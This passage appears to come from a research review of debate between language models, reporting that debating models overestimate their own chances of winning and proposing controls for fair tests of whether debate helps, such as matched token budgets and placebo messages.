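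A judge might hope to learn from each debater's confidence. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, asked ten models to privately estimate their chances of winning in 60 debates on policy questions. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should add up to about 100%.

On average, each side gave itself a 72.9% chance of winning after its opening speech and 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of debates, both sides finished with estimates above 75%. When models debated copies of themselves, their average estimate rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Telling them that their chance was exactly 50% lowered the opening average to 50.0%, but the average still rose to 57.1% by the end.

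College debaters are overconfident too. In a study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, they put their chance of winning at 65% on average. The models also estimated their chance of winning, not whether their assigned position was true, so a model could predict a win while rating its position as false. Even so, a high estimate is of little use to the judge if the opponent's is just as high. Rules that let a debate continue until one side predicts it will lose, or that give more weight to the more confident debater, would be unreliable with these models.

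### What would a fair test need?

A fair test of whether different knowledge helps should first measure what each agent and the judge know and believe on their own. Otherwise, accuracy after a debate may reflect what the judge already knew, as Carro and colleagues argue in their 2026 study.

The researchers could train two copies of a model on different subjects, such as airbag engineering and accident medicine, and ask questions that require both. They could then compare this pair with two copies trained on the same subject and equally accurate overall. If the pairs differed in accuracy, the mixed pair could win just because it had a better member, as the results for strong and weak teams show. They could also test one agent with all the documents to see how much there is to gain from sharing.

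The control also needs a large enough budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent samples that use as many tokens as a debate between K agents over T rounds:

samples = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the length of an answer divided by the combined length of the question and the answer. For three agents, three rounds, and answers as long as the question, r is one half and the formula gives 9 + 6 = 15 samples. A vote on nine answers uses as many answers as the debate but fewer tokens. Ferreira and colleagues' controls therefore favored debate in this respect, but debate still didn't outperform them.

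Finally, some agents should receive messages of the same length about an unrelated problem. If they improve as much as agents who read real arguments, the extra round of thinking explains the gain. The researchers should also record who changes whose mind, because an average accuracy score can't show whether the group used its members' expertise. It does so when, for example, the airbag specialist corrects the others about airbags and accepts correction about injuries.
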